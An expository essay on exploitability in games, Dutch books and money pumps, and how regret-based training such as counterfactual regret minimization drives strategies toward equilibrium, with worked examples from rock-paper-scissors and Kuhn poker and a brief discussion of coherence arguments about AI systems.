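# Exploitability in game-playing agents as a model of the pressure toward coherence

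## Exploiting an agent: the terms and a first example

In game theory, the exploitability of a strategy is how much more the best possible opponent can win against it than against perfect play. Researchers who write programs for poker and similar games try to reduce this number to zero, and many do so through repeated losses. An opponent finds a weakness, the program loses, and training adjusts it to lose less the next time. Philosophers and economists have an older, similar idea. In a Dutch book argument, an agent whose betting odds contradict one another accepts a set of bets that together lose it money whatever happens. A money pump similarly takes money from an agent whose preferences are circular.

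A question about training connects the two. If training penalizes an agent only for losses that some opponent inflicts on it, when does the agent end up with nothing left to exploit? An exploiter is an opponent chosen or trained to win as much as possible from one particular agent, and the answer depends in good part on which exploiters the agent meets.

### Games, strategies and exploitability

In its simplest form, a game consists of some players, a set of actions for each of them, and a rule that fixes every player's payoff for every combination of actions. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013), a tutorial on a method that came to dominate computer poker contests, introduces the terms with rock-paper-scissors. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. The winner gets 1, the loser gets −1, and two equal gestures give both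 players 0. The payoffs always sum to zero, so the game is called zero-sum.

A strategy is a rule for choosing actions. A player with a pure strategy takes the same action every time, while a player with a mixed strategy chooses among several actions with fixed probabilities. A player's expected payoff is the average of their payoffs over all combinations of both players' actions, weighted by how likely each combination is. A best response to a strategy is a strategy with the highest expected payoff against it. When every player's strategy is a best response to the others', the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, and no player gains by changing only their own strategy.

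Two-player zero-sum games have a further property, which the minimax theorem establishes. Each such game has a value: an average payoff that the first player can secure no matter what the second player does, and to which the second player can in turn hold the first. Ganzfried (2026), in *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, uses the value to define the exploitability of a strategy $\sigma_1$ for the first player:

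$$\text{exploitability}(\sigma_1) = v_1 - \min_{\sigma_2} u_1(\sigma_1, \sigma_2)$$

Here $v_1$ is the value of the game to the first player and $u_1$ is that player's expected payoff. The minimum is over all the opponent's strategies, so the formula gives the difference between the payoff the player could have guaranteed and the payoff the player's strategy gets against the worst opponent. Subtracting from the value matters in games that favour one seat, because even perfect play from the other seat loses on average. Exploitability is zero exactly when the strategy is part of a Nash equilibrium.

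Now suppose a player plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The table gives the opponent's payoff for each pure strategy.

| Opponent always plays | against rock (1/2) | against paper (1/4) | against scissors (1/4) | average per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | +1/4 |
| scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1/4 |

Paper is the best response, with an expected payoff of 1/4 per round. Mixing in another move would average that 1/4 with smaller payoffs, which is why, as Neller and Lanctot point out, some pure strategy is always among the best responses. The game treats both players alike, so its value is 0, and the exploitability of the rock-heavy strategy is 1/4 per round.

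The same arithmetic works for any mixture. Against a player who plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$, an opponent earns on average $r - s$ with paper, $s - p$ with rock and $p - r$ with scissors. These three payoffs add up to zero, so at least one is positive unless all three are zero, which happens only when $r = p = s = 1/3$. An opponent can therefore profit from any mixture except equal thirds.

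A player on equal thirds also only breaks even on average against everyone, including somebody who shows rock every round. An opponent who notices the rock-heavy pattern and switches to paper does better but gives up safety, because a player who always shows paper loses a full point per round to scissors. *StratFormer (2026)* addresses the same trade-off in poker agents that adapt to their opponents. A best response can itself become highly exploitable if it is based on a wrong model of the opponent.

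This example shows that penalising losses does not by itself reduce exploitability. Suppose the rock-heavy player trains against one opponent who always plays paper, and training penalises only losses to that opponent. The player shifts toward scissors until it plays scissors every time. It then never loses to the paper player, so training has nothing left to correct. But its exploitability has risen from 1/4 to 1, since an opponent who plays rock now beats it in every round. Whether further training lowers its exploitability depends on whether it meets such an opponent and how it responds, because if it simply switches to always playing paper, an opponent who plays scissors can exploit it just as fully.

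Published exploitability figures use different scales. For a pair of strategies, Ganzfried takes the larger of the two players' exploitabilities. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques (2026)* uses their average, and *No-Regret Strategy Solving in Imperfect-Information Games via Pre-Trained Embedding (2025)* uses their sum. If both players play the rock-heavy strategy, the larger figure and the average are both 1/4 and the sum is 1/2, so a twofold difference between papers may come only from the choice of definition.

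The restriction to two players and zero sums matters more. Ganzfried notes that exploitability is traditionally defined only for such games, and extends it to others as the largest amount any player could gain by changing strategy alone. That number is still zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium, but an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees a player the equilibrium payoff against any opponent, as it does in a two-player zero-sum game. Its payoff may depend on the other players choosing the same equilibrium. In Neller and Lanctot's example, Monica wants to see a film and Gary wants to go to a football game, but each would rather go along with the other than go alone. Both going to the film is an equilibrium, and so is both going to the football game. If Monica plays her part in one equilibrium and Gary plays his part in the other, they spend the evening apart and both get 0.

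Most of the work on exploitability comes from poker, which has its own units. The form researchers study most is two-player Texas hold'em. In each deal, called a hand, both players get two private cards and bet over four rounds while five shared cards appear. A player can fold, giving up the chips already wagered, or stay in to compare cards at the end. Before the deal, one player must bet a small blind and the other a big blind, which is twice as large, and they swap roles after each hand. Researchers report results in thousandths of a big blind per hand, or mbb/g. According to *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), a paper on a program that beat professional players, professionals consider 50 mbb/g a sizable margin, and a player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/g.

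The 750 is the average of the 1,000 lost as the big blind and the 500 lost as the small blind. No opponent can win more than the blinds from a player who always folds, so 750 is also that player's exploitability. A program with a higher exploitability would lose less against its worst-case opponent if it folded every hand.

A poker strategy also consists of far more than three probabilities. Players cannot see each other's private cards, so many different positions look the same to the player whose turn it is. All the positions that a player cannot tell apart form an information set, and a strategy assigns probabilities to folding, calling and raising at every information set. The definition of exploitability stays the same.

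### Money pumps and Dutch books

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) describes a professor in 1955 with three possible contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers C to A because it pays a lot more. He prefers B to C, and A to B, because in each case a large gain in prestige costs only a little salary. He starts with A. The dean offers him C, then B, then A again, for a $20 bribe each time. He pays each time because he prefers the new contract to the one he has. He ends up with the contract he began with and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the offers.

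This is a money pump: a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with what it had and less money. No single trade in the series is a mistake by the professor's own lights. The trouble is that no set of numbers could score the three contracts so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. His preferences therefore conflict with expected utility theory, on which an agent ranks its options by giving each possible outcome a number, its utility, and averaging those numbers by probability. (A professor who knew the dean's whole plan could refuse the early trades. Gustafsson accepts this objection to the simple version and builds others that work against agents with foresight.)

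A Dutch book exploits an agent's beliefs, as a money pump exploits its preferences. The philosopher Alan Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, defines it as a set of bets, bought or sold at prices the agent finds acceptable, that guarantees the agent a net loss. The usual assumption is that an agent with a given degree of belief in a claim will pay that fraction of a dollar for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) gives the example of someone who assigns a coin a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails. A bookie can sell that person both tickets for $1.30, and exactly one of them will pay $1, so the person loses 30 cents however the coin lands. If the two prices added up to 90 cents, the bookie would buy both tickets instead and make 10 cents.

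The standard theorem is that any set of prices that breaks the laws of probability allows a Dutch book. Hájek stresses that the argument also needs the converse, that prices obeying those laws allow none. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved the converse independently in 1955. Without it, the threat of a sure loss would be no reason to obey the laws, since people who obeyed them might face the same threat. Choices are coherent if they allow neither a Dutch book nor a money pump.

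### Where the likeness holds and where it stops

In each of these cases, someone profits from the agent and needs to know only a pattern in its behavior. The bookie knows the agent's prices but has no inside information about the coin. The dean knows the professor's preferences among the contracts. A best response in rock-paper-scissors uses the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, without knowing the next gesture. The agent can also protect itself by changing that pattern, without learning anything about the other person.

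A Dutch book guarantees a profit, whereas a best response wins only on average. An opponent who always plays paper loses whenever the rock-heavy player shows scissors, which is one round in four on average. Over a hundred rounds, the paper player's expected profit is 25 points, with a standard deviation of about 8, so they finish ahead in well over 99 of 100 such matches, but a profit is never certain. A best response maximises the average profit in the formula above, while a bookie looks for the bets whose worst outcome is as good as possible. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) uses "exploitability" differently, to mean the largest profit that a trader can guarantee against a language model's stated probabilities. Arbitrage, or riskless profit, is formally linked to equilibrium in games, but one exploitable player is not enough to turn an average loss into a certain one.

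The comparison between exploitability and incoherence interests people who expect training to make AI systems coherent. Riley Harris, summarising a paper by the philosopher Adam Bales, traces the strong form of this expectation to Steve Omohundro in 2008. On this view, an AI system will maximise expected utility, because otherwise it could accept a series of trades that ends in a guaranteed loss. Bales rejects every step of this reasoning. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) makes the weaker claim that the arguments suggest some pressure toward coherence but don't show that a system will certainly become coherent. In another piece, AI Impacts says this pressure might come from the process that produced the system, the system's own efforts, and selection among systems.

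There is some recent evidence of a trend in this direction. *AI Revealed Preferences (2026)* compared 20 language models and found that more capable models had fewer circular preferences on a set of questions from Quora, with a correlation of −0.67. Part of the effect came from weaker models that tended to choose an option for its position in the list. Without the models where this bias was strong, the Quora correlation weakened to −0.60, and on GDPval, a set of professional work tasks, it was −0.25 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even the stronger correlation leaves open whether losses to anyone contributed to the trend.

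Games help fill that gap. Hájek observes that a literal reading of the Dutch book argument needs a bookie who exists, wants the agent's money and will take either side of any bet, and that an agent who sees such a person coming can refuse every bet. A poker program training against an exploiter can't avoid losses this way. Its opponent exists, the opponent's winnings directly affect the program's next adjustment, and the program still loses its blinds if it folds every hand.

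## When an exploitable player can also be Dutch-booked

A bookie needs prices, and a player in a game does not quote any. Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, read the bets off the player's moves instead. A player who takes action $j$ when action $k$ was available apparently expects at least as much from $j$ as from $k$. That player should then accept a side bet that pays whatever $j$ earns and costs whatever $k$ would have earned. To the player, the bet is worth

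$$u_i(j, s_{-i}) - u_i(k, s_{-i})$$

where $u_i$ is the payoff to player $i$ and $s_{-i}$ stands for the actions of everyone else. An observer outside the game acts as the bookie. Before play starts she decides how many units of each side bet she wants and seals the numbers in envelopes, one for each action. Each player then opens only the envelope for the action they took, and the two sides settle up.

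In rock-paper-scissors, a player who shows rock accepts a side bet that pays the difference between rock's payoff and paper's. The player wins 2 if the opponent shows scissors, because rock wins and paper would have lost, and loses 1 otherwise. The bet is fair or better for anyone who thinks the opponent has at least a one-in-three chance of showing scissors. Anyone who thinks the chance is lower should have shown paper.

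The construction assumes that players value money linearly, so they will accept any multiple of a bet they like and any sum of such bets. The observer uses only the game's payoffs, which everybody knows, and the players' actions, and does not need to assume that the players have probabilities in their heads.

### Individual, common and joint coherence

Nau and McCardle set three increasingly strict standards for the players. The weakest, individual coherence, rules out any action whose own side bets can lose the player money whatever the others do. By a theorem of the statistician Bruno de Finetti, a set of bets avoids a sure loss exactly when some probability distribution gives every bet an expected value of zero or more. For the side bets on an action, such a distribution is a belief about the other players under which that action does at least as well as every alternative. So an action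 is individually coherent exactly when it is a best response to some belief, however odd.

Common knowledge of individual coherence also rules out actions that make sense only if another player makes a mistake. It eliminates every individually incoherent action, then every action that makes sense only against those already eliminated, and so on until no more can be removed. In Nau and McCardle's first example, Row chooses top or bottom and Column chooses left or right. Row gets 1 less from bottom than from top, whichever column is played. Right is individually coherent because it is Column's best response to bottom, but it makes sense only if Column expects Row to choose bottom by mistake.

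The observer takes two units of the side bet on bottom against top, and one unit of the side bet on right against left.

| Outcome | Payoffs (Row, Column) | Observer wins from Row | Observer wins from Column | Observer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| top, left | 2, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| top, right | 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| bottom, left | 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| bottom, right | 0, 2 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

She breaks even at top-left and wins everywhere else. She needs the second unit on Row because with one unit of each bet she would only break even at bottom-right.

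Joint coherence is the strictest of the three. An outcome, meaning one action by each player, is jointly coherent if the observer has no combination of side bets that wins money at that outcome and never loses money at any other. A game from the economist Douglas Bernheim shows why this goes beyond striking out blunders (Row's payoff comes first):

| | left | centre | right |
|---|---|---|---|
| top | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 |
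| middle | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 |
| bottom | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 |

Row's best response is top if Column plays right and bottom if Column plays left. Column's best response is left if Row plays top and right if Row plays bottom. Each of these four actions is a best response to another of them, so none is eliminated. But if the observer takes one unit of every side bet on those four actions, she wins 3 when each player uses one of them, 1 when only one player does, and nothing at middle-centre, the only jointly coherent outcome. At top-left, for instance, Row pays her 12 and she pays Column 9.

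Column therefore makes a net gain on the side bets at top-left. The sure loss falls on the two players together, because each is betting on outguessing the other and they cannot both be right. An outcome can be jointly incoherent even if a particular player in it does not lose money to the observer.

### The link to correlated equilibrium

The jointly coherent outcomes are those that can occur in a correlated equilibrium. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) illustrates such an equilibrium with the game of chicken, in which two players each choose to yield or dare. If both yield, each gets 6. If both dare, each gets nothing. If only one dares, that player gets 7 and the other gets 2. A mediator picks with equal probability among the three outcomes in which at least one player yields, and privately tells each player only their own move.

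When the mediator tells a player to yield, that player knows the other is equally likely to yield or dare. Yielding then earns 4 on average, while daring would earn 3.5. When the mediator tells a player to dare, that player knows the other will yield, so obeying earns 7 instead of 6. The mediator's distribution is a correlated equilibrium because neither player gains by disobeying. Each player averages 5 under it, compared with $4\tfrac{2}{3}$ in the game's mixed Nash equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the recommendations are independent.

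Nau and McCardle proved that an outcome is jointly coherent exactly when some correlated equilibrium gives it positive probability. The "if" half is easy to prove. Suppose a correlated equilibrium $\pi$ gives the outcome $d$ positive probability. No player gains by disobeying the recommendations of $\pi$, so under $\pi$ every side bet, and every combination of them, is worth at least zero on average to the players who accept it. A combination that never pays the players anything and costs them money at $d$ would be worth less than zero on average, so the observer cannot construct one.

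For the other half, put the side bets into a matrix $A$ with a row for each outcome and a column for each bet. If the vector $\alpha$ lists how many units the observer takes of each bet, then $A\alpha$ lists what the players receive from her at each outcome. Let $b$ be a vector with a negative entry at $d$ and zeros elsewhere. A standard lemma behind linear programming states that exactly one of these two systems has a solution:

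$$\text{(i)}\quad A\alpha \le b,\ \ \alpha \ge 0 \qquad\qquad \text{(ii)}\quad \pi A \ge 0,\ \ \pi b < 0,\ \ \pi \ge 0$$

A solution to (i) is a combination of bets that profits at $d$ without risk. If the observer has none, (ii) has a solution $\pi$, which can be scaled into a probability distribution over outcomes. The condition $\pi b < 0$ forces $\pi$ to give $d$ positive probability. The condition $\pi A \ge 0$ means that for every player $i$ and every pair of actions $j$ and $k$,

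$$\sum_{s:\, s_i = j} \pi(s)\,\big[u_i(j, s_{-i}) - u_i(k, s_{-i})\big] \ge 0$$

and these inequalities are the definition of a correlated equilibrium.

A jointly coherent outcome always exists, because no set of bets wins the observer money in every outcome. Nau and McCardle prove this by scaling down her bets until the amounts on each action sum to at most 1, then treating each amount $\alpha_{jk}$ as the probability of moving from action $j$ to action $k$. Some mixture of actions is unchanged by these moves. A player who uses that mixture gives up, on average, as much of each action's payoff as they get back, so the bets cancel on average whatever the other players do.

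Aumann had reached correlated equilibrium by a different route. If every player maximises expected payoff given what they know, and all of them start from the same prior, the distribution of play is a correlated equilibrium. The shared prior is the contentious assumption, and Nau and McCardle derive it instead, since players who give the observer no safe profit act as if they shared one. Nau's *Arbitrage-Free Equilibria of Noncooperative Games* extends the result to risk-averse players. For each event, these players must agree on their probability multiplied by how much an extra dollar is worth to them in that event, but their actual beliefs may differ.

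### Coherent and beaten every round

In any correlated equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, each player's overall action frequencies form an optimal strategy, with an exploitability of zero. Let $v$ be the game's value to Row. Row does at least as well by following its recommended actions as by always taking any one fixed action. Against any frequencies of Column's actions, some fixed action earns Row at least $v$, so Row's payoff is at least $v$. By the same reasoning, Column's payoff is at least $-v$. The two payoffs sum to zero, so Row gets exactly $v$, as *Correlated optimin* (2026) also proves. No fixed action can therefore earn Row more than $v$ against Column's overall frequencies, so those frequencies are optimal for Column. The same argument shows that Row's frequencies are optimal for Row.

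This argument does not use the mediator's private messages, so the result extends to coarse correlated equilibria, a wider class in which no player gains by committing to one fixed action before hearing the recommendation. MacQueen (2023) proves this in *A Proof that Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Implies Nash Equilibrium*.

A jointly coherent outcome in a zero-sum game can therefore contain only actions that some optimal strategy uses. Sometimes this is enough to catch an exploitable player. In another game from Aumann's paper, Row receives these amounts and Column pays them:

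| | left | centre | right |
|---|---|---|---|
| top | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| middle | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| bottom | −2 | −9 | 9 |

Row's only optimal strategy is top, and Column's is left. Suppose that Row plays middle, expecting centre with probability 2/3 and right otherwise, while Column plays centre, expecting bottom with probability 2/3 and middle otherwise. Each expects to win 3 on average, although the game is zero-sum. An observer can profit from this disagreement with one unit of each side bet against top or left. She wins 4 if both players choose something other than their optimal strategy, 3 if only Row does, and 1 if only Column does, and she never loses. In this game, any exploitable strategy sometimes uses an action that no optimal strategy uses, so it sometimes gives her a safe profit.

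Rock-paper-scissors is different, because its only optimal strategy uses all three gestures. If both players independently choose each gesture with probability 1/3, each of the nine outcomes has probability 1/9, and this distribution is a correlated equilibrium. By the theorem, all nine outcomes are jointly coherent, including rock against paper. A player who always shows rock therefore meets all three standards in every round, even while losing every round to an opponent who always shows paper.

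An observer cannot Dutch-book a player who always shows rock. The player accepts side bets against paper and against scissors, and both pay the player if the opponent shows scissors, so no combination of them is a sure loss. Always showing rock is a best response to the belief that the opponent will show scissors, and individual coherence does not require that belief to be true, or to change after a hundred rounds of paper. Exploitability depends on how often a player takes each action, which a single outcome does not show.

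### What the observer wins over many rounds

The observer can do better if she bets on many rounds. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, study repeated play using a measure that compares each action with each possible substitute. Over $T$ rounds, let

$$D(j,k) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t:\, s_i^t = j} \big[u_i(k, s_{-i}^t) - u_i(j, s_{-i}^t)\big]$$

This is how much more player $i$ would have earned per round by playing $k$ every time they played $j$. If the difference is positive, Hart and Mas-Colell call it the player's regret for having played $j$ instead of $k$.

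Each bracket is also a side bet of Nau and McCardle's with the sign reversed, so it is the observer's winnings on one unit of that bet in that round. The next step comes from neither paper and simply combines their definitions. Suppose the observer bets the same amounts in every round, with at most one unit in total on each action. (Without a limit she could double her winnings by doubling her bets.) Over the $T$ rounds she wins $\sum_{j,k}\alpha_{jk}D(j,k)$ per round from this player. The bets on different actions do not affect one another, so for each action $j$ she does best to put her whole unit on the substitute with the largest $D(j,k)$, or to bet nothing if none is positive. The most she could have won is

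$$\sum_j \max\Big(0,\ \max_{k} D(j,k)\Big)$$

A player's swap regret is how much the player would have gained by replacing each action, wherever they played it, with the best substitute for it. *Learning Correlated Equilibria in Mean-Field Games* (Muller, Elie et al., 2022) defines a correlated equilibrium as a distribution under which no rule for swapping a player's recommended strategies raises that player's expected payoff.

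For a player who always shows rock, the sum has a single term, and it depends on the opponent.

| Opponent | Rock player's payoff per round | Best substitute for rock | Swap regret per round | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always paper | −1 | scissors | 2 | 1 |
| always rock | 0 | paper | 1 | 1 |
| equal thirds | 0 | none better | 0 | 1 |
| always scissors | 1 | none better | 0 | 1 |

Against the paper player, the observer now wins 2 per round, more than the 1 that the opponent wins, because scissors would have turned a loss into a win. This is not strictly a Dutch book, since she would have needed to know the best bets in advance. But the paper player is so predictable that she could find them after a few rounds and win from then on.

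In a two-player zero-sum game, a player whose average payoff is $\delta$ below the value of the game has swap regret of at least $\delta$. Some fixed action would have earned at least the value against the same sequence of opposing moves, so replacing every action with that one would have gained the player at least $\delta$ per round. The observer can therefore also win at least $\delta$ from this player.

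A player can be exploitable and still have no regret, as the last two rows of the table show. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, but it leaves no regret against an opponent who mixes equally or always shows scissors, and neither opponent takes advantage of it.

### When all the players stop regretting

Hart and Mas-Colell prove that all players' swap regrets fall to zero exactly when the combined record of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. They also give a simple rule, regret matching, in which a player switches away from their last action with probabilities proportional to the regrets. If every player follows it, the record approaches that set with probability one, though it need not settle on any single equilibrium. In a variant, one player can drive their own regrets to zero whatever the others do, using the same kind of balancing mixture that Nau and McCardle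 used to make the observer's bets cancel.

In a two-player zero-sum game, this means that if both players' swap regrets vanish, their overall frequencies approach optimal strategies. It isn't enough for one player's regret to vanish. A player who always plays rock has no regret against one who always plays scissors, but the scissors player has a swap regret of 2, since paper would have won every round that scissors lost. If the scissors player exploits rock by switching to paper, the rock player starts to lose and has regrets too.

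*Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* (Foster and Vohra, 1997) reaches the same set of equilibria through the players' beliefs. Each player makes calibrated forecasts of the other's moves, meaning that in the rounds where a player gave heads a 30% chance, heads comes up 30% of the time. If each player also plays a best response to its forecasts, the record of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. A player can stay calibrated against any opponent if its forecasts are partly random.

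The result needs a condition on how players break ties, as a counterexample from Foster and Vohra shows. In matching pennies, Row wins if the two coins match and Column wins if they differ. Both players forecast heads with probability one half in every round, which leaves them indifferent, and both then play heads in even rounds and tails in odd ones. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Column's overall frequencies are optimal, and every move Column makes is a best response to Column's belief, but Column loses every round because its moves follow a predictable pattern that Row's moves match. Column's swap regret is 2 per round, because swapping heads and tails would have won every time.

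Ordinary regret, which compares past play with a single fixed action, is not enough to rule out Dutch books. An example in Brandl (2026), in *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium*, shows the difference. Column's payoff is always zero, and Row's payoffs are these:

| | left | right |
|---|---|---|
| top | 4 | 0 |
| middle | 2 | 2 |
| bottom | 3 | 3 |

Row and Column play top-left half the time, and middle-left and middle-right a quarter of the time each. Row averages 3. Row gets 1 less from middle than from bottom whatever Column does, so an observer who takes the side bet on middle against bottom wins 1 for certain every time Row plays middle. This is a Dutch book in the strictest sense. Row's swap regret is 1/2 per round, but Row has no ordinary regret, because always playing top or always playing bottom would also have averaged 3, and always playing middle would have averaged 2.

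Brandl's main result derives correlated equilibrium without any bets. He considers rules that specify, for every game, which distributions of recommendations a mediator may use. If players would follow the same recommendations in each of two games, they should also follow them when a lottery decides which game they are playing. If a player has two copies of the same action, it should not matter which copy the mediator names, as long as the choice reveals nothing about the other players. The mediator must never recommend an action that does worse than some other action whatever the other players do. The rule must also permit at least one distribution in every game, permit mixtures of permitted distributions, and permit the limit of permitted distributions when payoffs change gradually. Correlated equilibrium is the only rule that meets all these conditions.

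None of the conditions involves an opponent or a loss, and together they imply that players maximise expected utility. They restrict the whole distribution of play, so in rock-paper-scissors they permit only independent play in which each player chooses all three moves with equal probability. But the distribution covers all the players, just as the swap-regret condition in Hart and Mas-Colell's result applies to all of them, and the conditions guarantee nothing to a player whose opponent ignores the mediator.

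*In Search of Lost Correlation* (Chambers, Cugnon de Sévricourt and Turansick, 2026) considers an observer with less information, who knows how often each player takes each action but not which actions coincide. For a fee, she advises players to switch actions. Players can compensate one another, so they accept as a group if, at every outcome, they gain at least as much from the switches as the fees cost them. In one example, both players get 9 at top-left, 1 at bottom-middle, and 0 everywhere else. Row plays top and bottom equally often, and Column plays left a quarter of the time and middle the rest. The observer advises Column to play left instead of middle. She charges Column 9 whenever Column would have played middle, and pays Row 10 whenever Row plays bottom. Her average profit is $9 \times \tfrac{3}{4} - 10 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{7}{4}$. Chambers et al. prove that she can make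 an expected profit exactly when the frequencies fit no correlated equilibrium.

Nau and McCardle (1991), in *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium*, go beyond theorems about observers and describe arbitrageurs as a selective pressure on real agents. They write that "Bayesians are made, not born." In their account, people need not calculate expected utilities. They inherit and pass on rules of thumb, and the market shapes these rules until the people who use them look rational.

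The strength of such pressure depends on whether it penalizes missed wins as well as losses. An opponent takes only what a player loses in the game, so if two players always show rock against each other, neither loses anything. The observer in the same match can win 1 per round from each of them because she also exploits the wins they miss. A learning rule that reduces swap regret likewise corrects a player for both losses and missed wins.

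## Training by regret: counterfactual regret minimization step by step

*Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced counterfactual regret minimization, or CFR, which uses regret to train programs for games with hidden cards. Two copies of a program play each other many times, and each records its regret at every information set, meaning how much better it would have done by acting differently. Neither copy is an exploiter, since neither looks for the best response to a fixed opponent. With enough play, the average of their strategies nevertheless becomes as hard to exploit as the designer wants.

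### Regret matching

The rule at the centre of CFR is a simple form of Hart and Mas-Colell's regret matching. For each action $a$, the player keeps a running total $R^T(a)$ of how much more it would have earned over $T$ rounds by always playing $a$. In the next round it plays each action with a probability proportional to its total and treats negative totals as zero:

$$\sigma^{T+1}(a) = \frac{\max(R^T(a), 0)}{\sum_b \max(R^T(b), 0)}$$

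If no total is positive, the player chooses all actions with equal probability.

Neller and Lanctot work through two rounds of rock-paper-scissors. A player shows rock, loses to paper, and has a regret of 1 for not showing paper and 2 for not showing scissors. The next mixture is therefore no rock, 1/3 paper and 2/3 scissors. If the player then shows scissors and loses to rock, regret rises by 1 for rock and 2 for paper. The totals are now 1 for rock, 3 for paper and 2 for scissors, so the third mixture is 1/6 rock, 1/2 paper and 1/3 scissors.

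An opponent who knows the rule can also calculate that mixture and win 1/3 per round on average by showing scissors. A regret-matching player's current strategy is often easy to exploit in this way. The guarantee applies to the average strategy when both players follow the rule.

### From low regret to low exploitability

Let $u$ be player 1's payoff in a two-player zero-sum game, and let $\sigma_1^t$ and $\sigma_2^t$ be the strategies in round $t$. Measured against the best single strategy in hindsight, the players' average regrets are:

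$$R_1 = \max_{\sigma_1} \frac{1}{T}\sum_t u(\sigma_1, \sigma_2^t) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_t u(\sigma_1^t, \sigma_2^t)$$

$$R_2 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t u(\sigma_1^t, \sigma_2^t) - \min_{\sigma_2} \frac{1}{T}\sum_t u(\sigma_1^t, \sigma_2)$$

A fixed strategy earns the same against all $T$ opposing strategies in turn as it earns against their average, $\bar\sigma$. When the two regrets are added, the payoffs from actual play cancel:

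$$R_1 + R_2 = \max_{\sigma_1} u(\sigma_1, \bar\sigma_2) - \min_{\sigma_2} u(\bar\sigma_1, \sigma_2)$$

The right-hand side is the sum of the two average strategies' exploitabilities. If each regret is at most $\varepsilon$, neither player can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by switching from their average strategy, which makes the pair a $2\varepsilon$-equilibrium.

This identity explains how training can remove exploitable weaknesses without an exploiter. The first term in $R_1$ is what a best response to player 2's average strategy would earn. Player 1 doesn't have to play that best response, only to earn nearly as much. If player 2 also earns nearly as much as its own best response would, an outsider could gain little against either player's average strategy.

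The argument needs the payoffs to sum to zero, because otherwise the middle terms do not cancel.

### Splitting regret among information sets

Regret matching over a poker player's complete strategies is impractical because there are too many of them. Zinkevich and colleagues instead ran a separate regret-matching rule at each information set.

Kuhn poker is small enough to show how this works. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip and gets one card, and player 1 acts first. A bet costs one more chip.

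| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1 again | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | | higher card wins 1 |
| pass | bet | fold | player 2 wins 1 |
| pass | bet | call | higher card wins 2 |
| bet | fold | | player 1 wins 1 |
| bet | call | | higher card wins 2 |

Each player has six information sets, one for each combination of a card and a betting situation.

For an action $a$ at an information set $I$ of player $i$, the counterfactual value in round $t$ is

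$$v_i^t(I, a) = \sum_{h \in I} \pi_{-i}^t(h)\, u_i^t(h, a)$$

The sum is over the positions $h$ that player $i$ cannot tell apart. The term $u_i^t(h, a)$ is player $i$'s expected payoff if it takes action $a$ at $h$ and everyone then follows their round-$t$ strategies. The weight $\pi_{-i}^t(h)$ is the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices lead to $h$ if player $i$ does everything it can to get there, and this supposition makes the value counterfactual.

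The total regret for $a$ is the sum, over all rounds so far, of the difference between this value and the value of the mixture the player used:

$$R^T(I, a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[ v_i^t(I, a) - \sum_b \sigma^t(I, b)\, v_i^t(I, b) \Big]$$

Regret matching then sets the next mixture at $I$. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret for its whole strategy is at most the sum, over its information sets, of the largest positive regret at each, so driving every local regret to zero also drives the whole strategy's regret to zero.

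### Four iterations with the jack

At the information set where player 1 holds the jack and is about to make the first move, the weights add up to 1/3, because player 1 gets the jack one time in three and player 2 has not acted yet. In the first iteration, both players choose every action with probability 1/2.

Betting the jack wins 1 if player 2 folds and loses 2 if player 2 calls, for an average of −1/2. Passing loses 1 if player 2 passes. If player 2 bets, player 1 folds or calls with equal probability and loses 1½ on average, so passing is worth −5/4 overall. The half-and-half mixture is worth −7/8. The regret for betting is $\tfrac13(-\tfrac12 + \tfrac78) = \tfrac18$, and the regret for passing is $-\tfrac18$. Only betting has positive total regret, so player 1 always bets the jack in the second iteration.

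The same calculation at the other eleven information sets makes player 1 bet every card and player 2 call with the queen and the king. Betting the jack now loses 2 every time, while passing would lose only 1, because player 1 has also learned to fold the jack to a bet.

| Iteration | Probability of betting the jack | Payoff from betting | Payoff from passing | Total regret, betting | Total regret, passing | Average probability so far |
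|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | −1/2 | −5/4 | 1/8 | −1/8 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | −1 | 1/8 | 5/24 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 3/8 | −2 | −1 | −1/12 | 1/3 | 5/8 |
| 4 | 0 | −2 | −1 | −5/12 | 1/3 | 15/32 |

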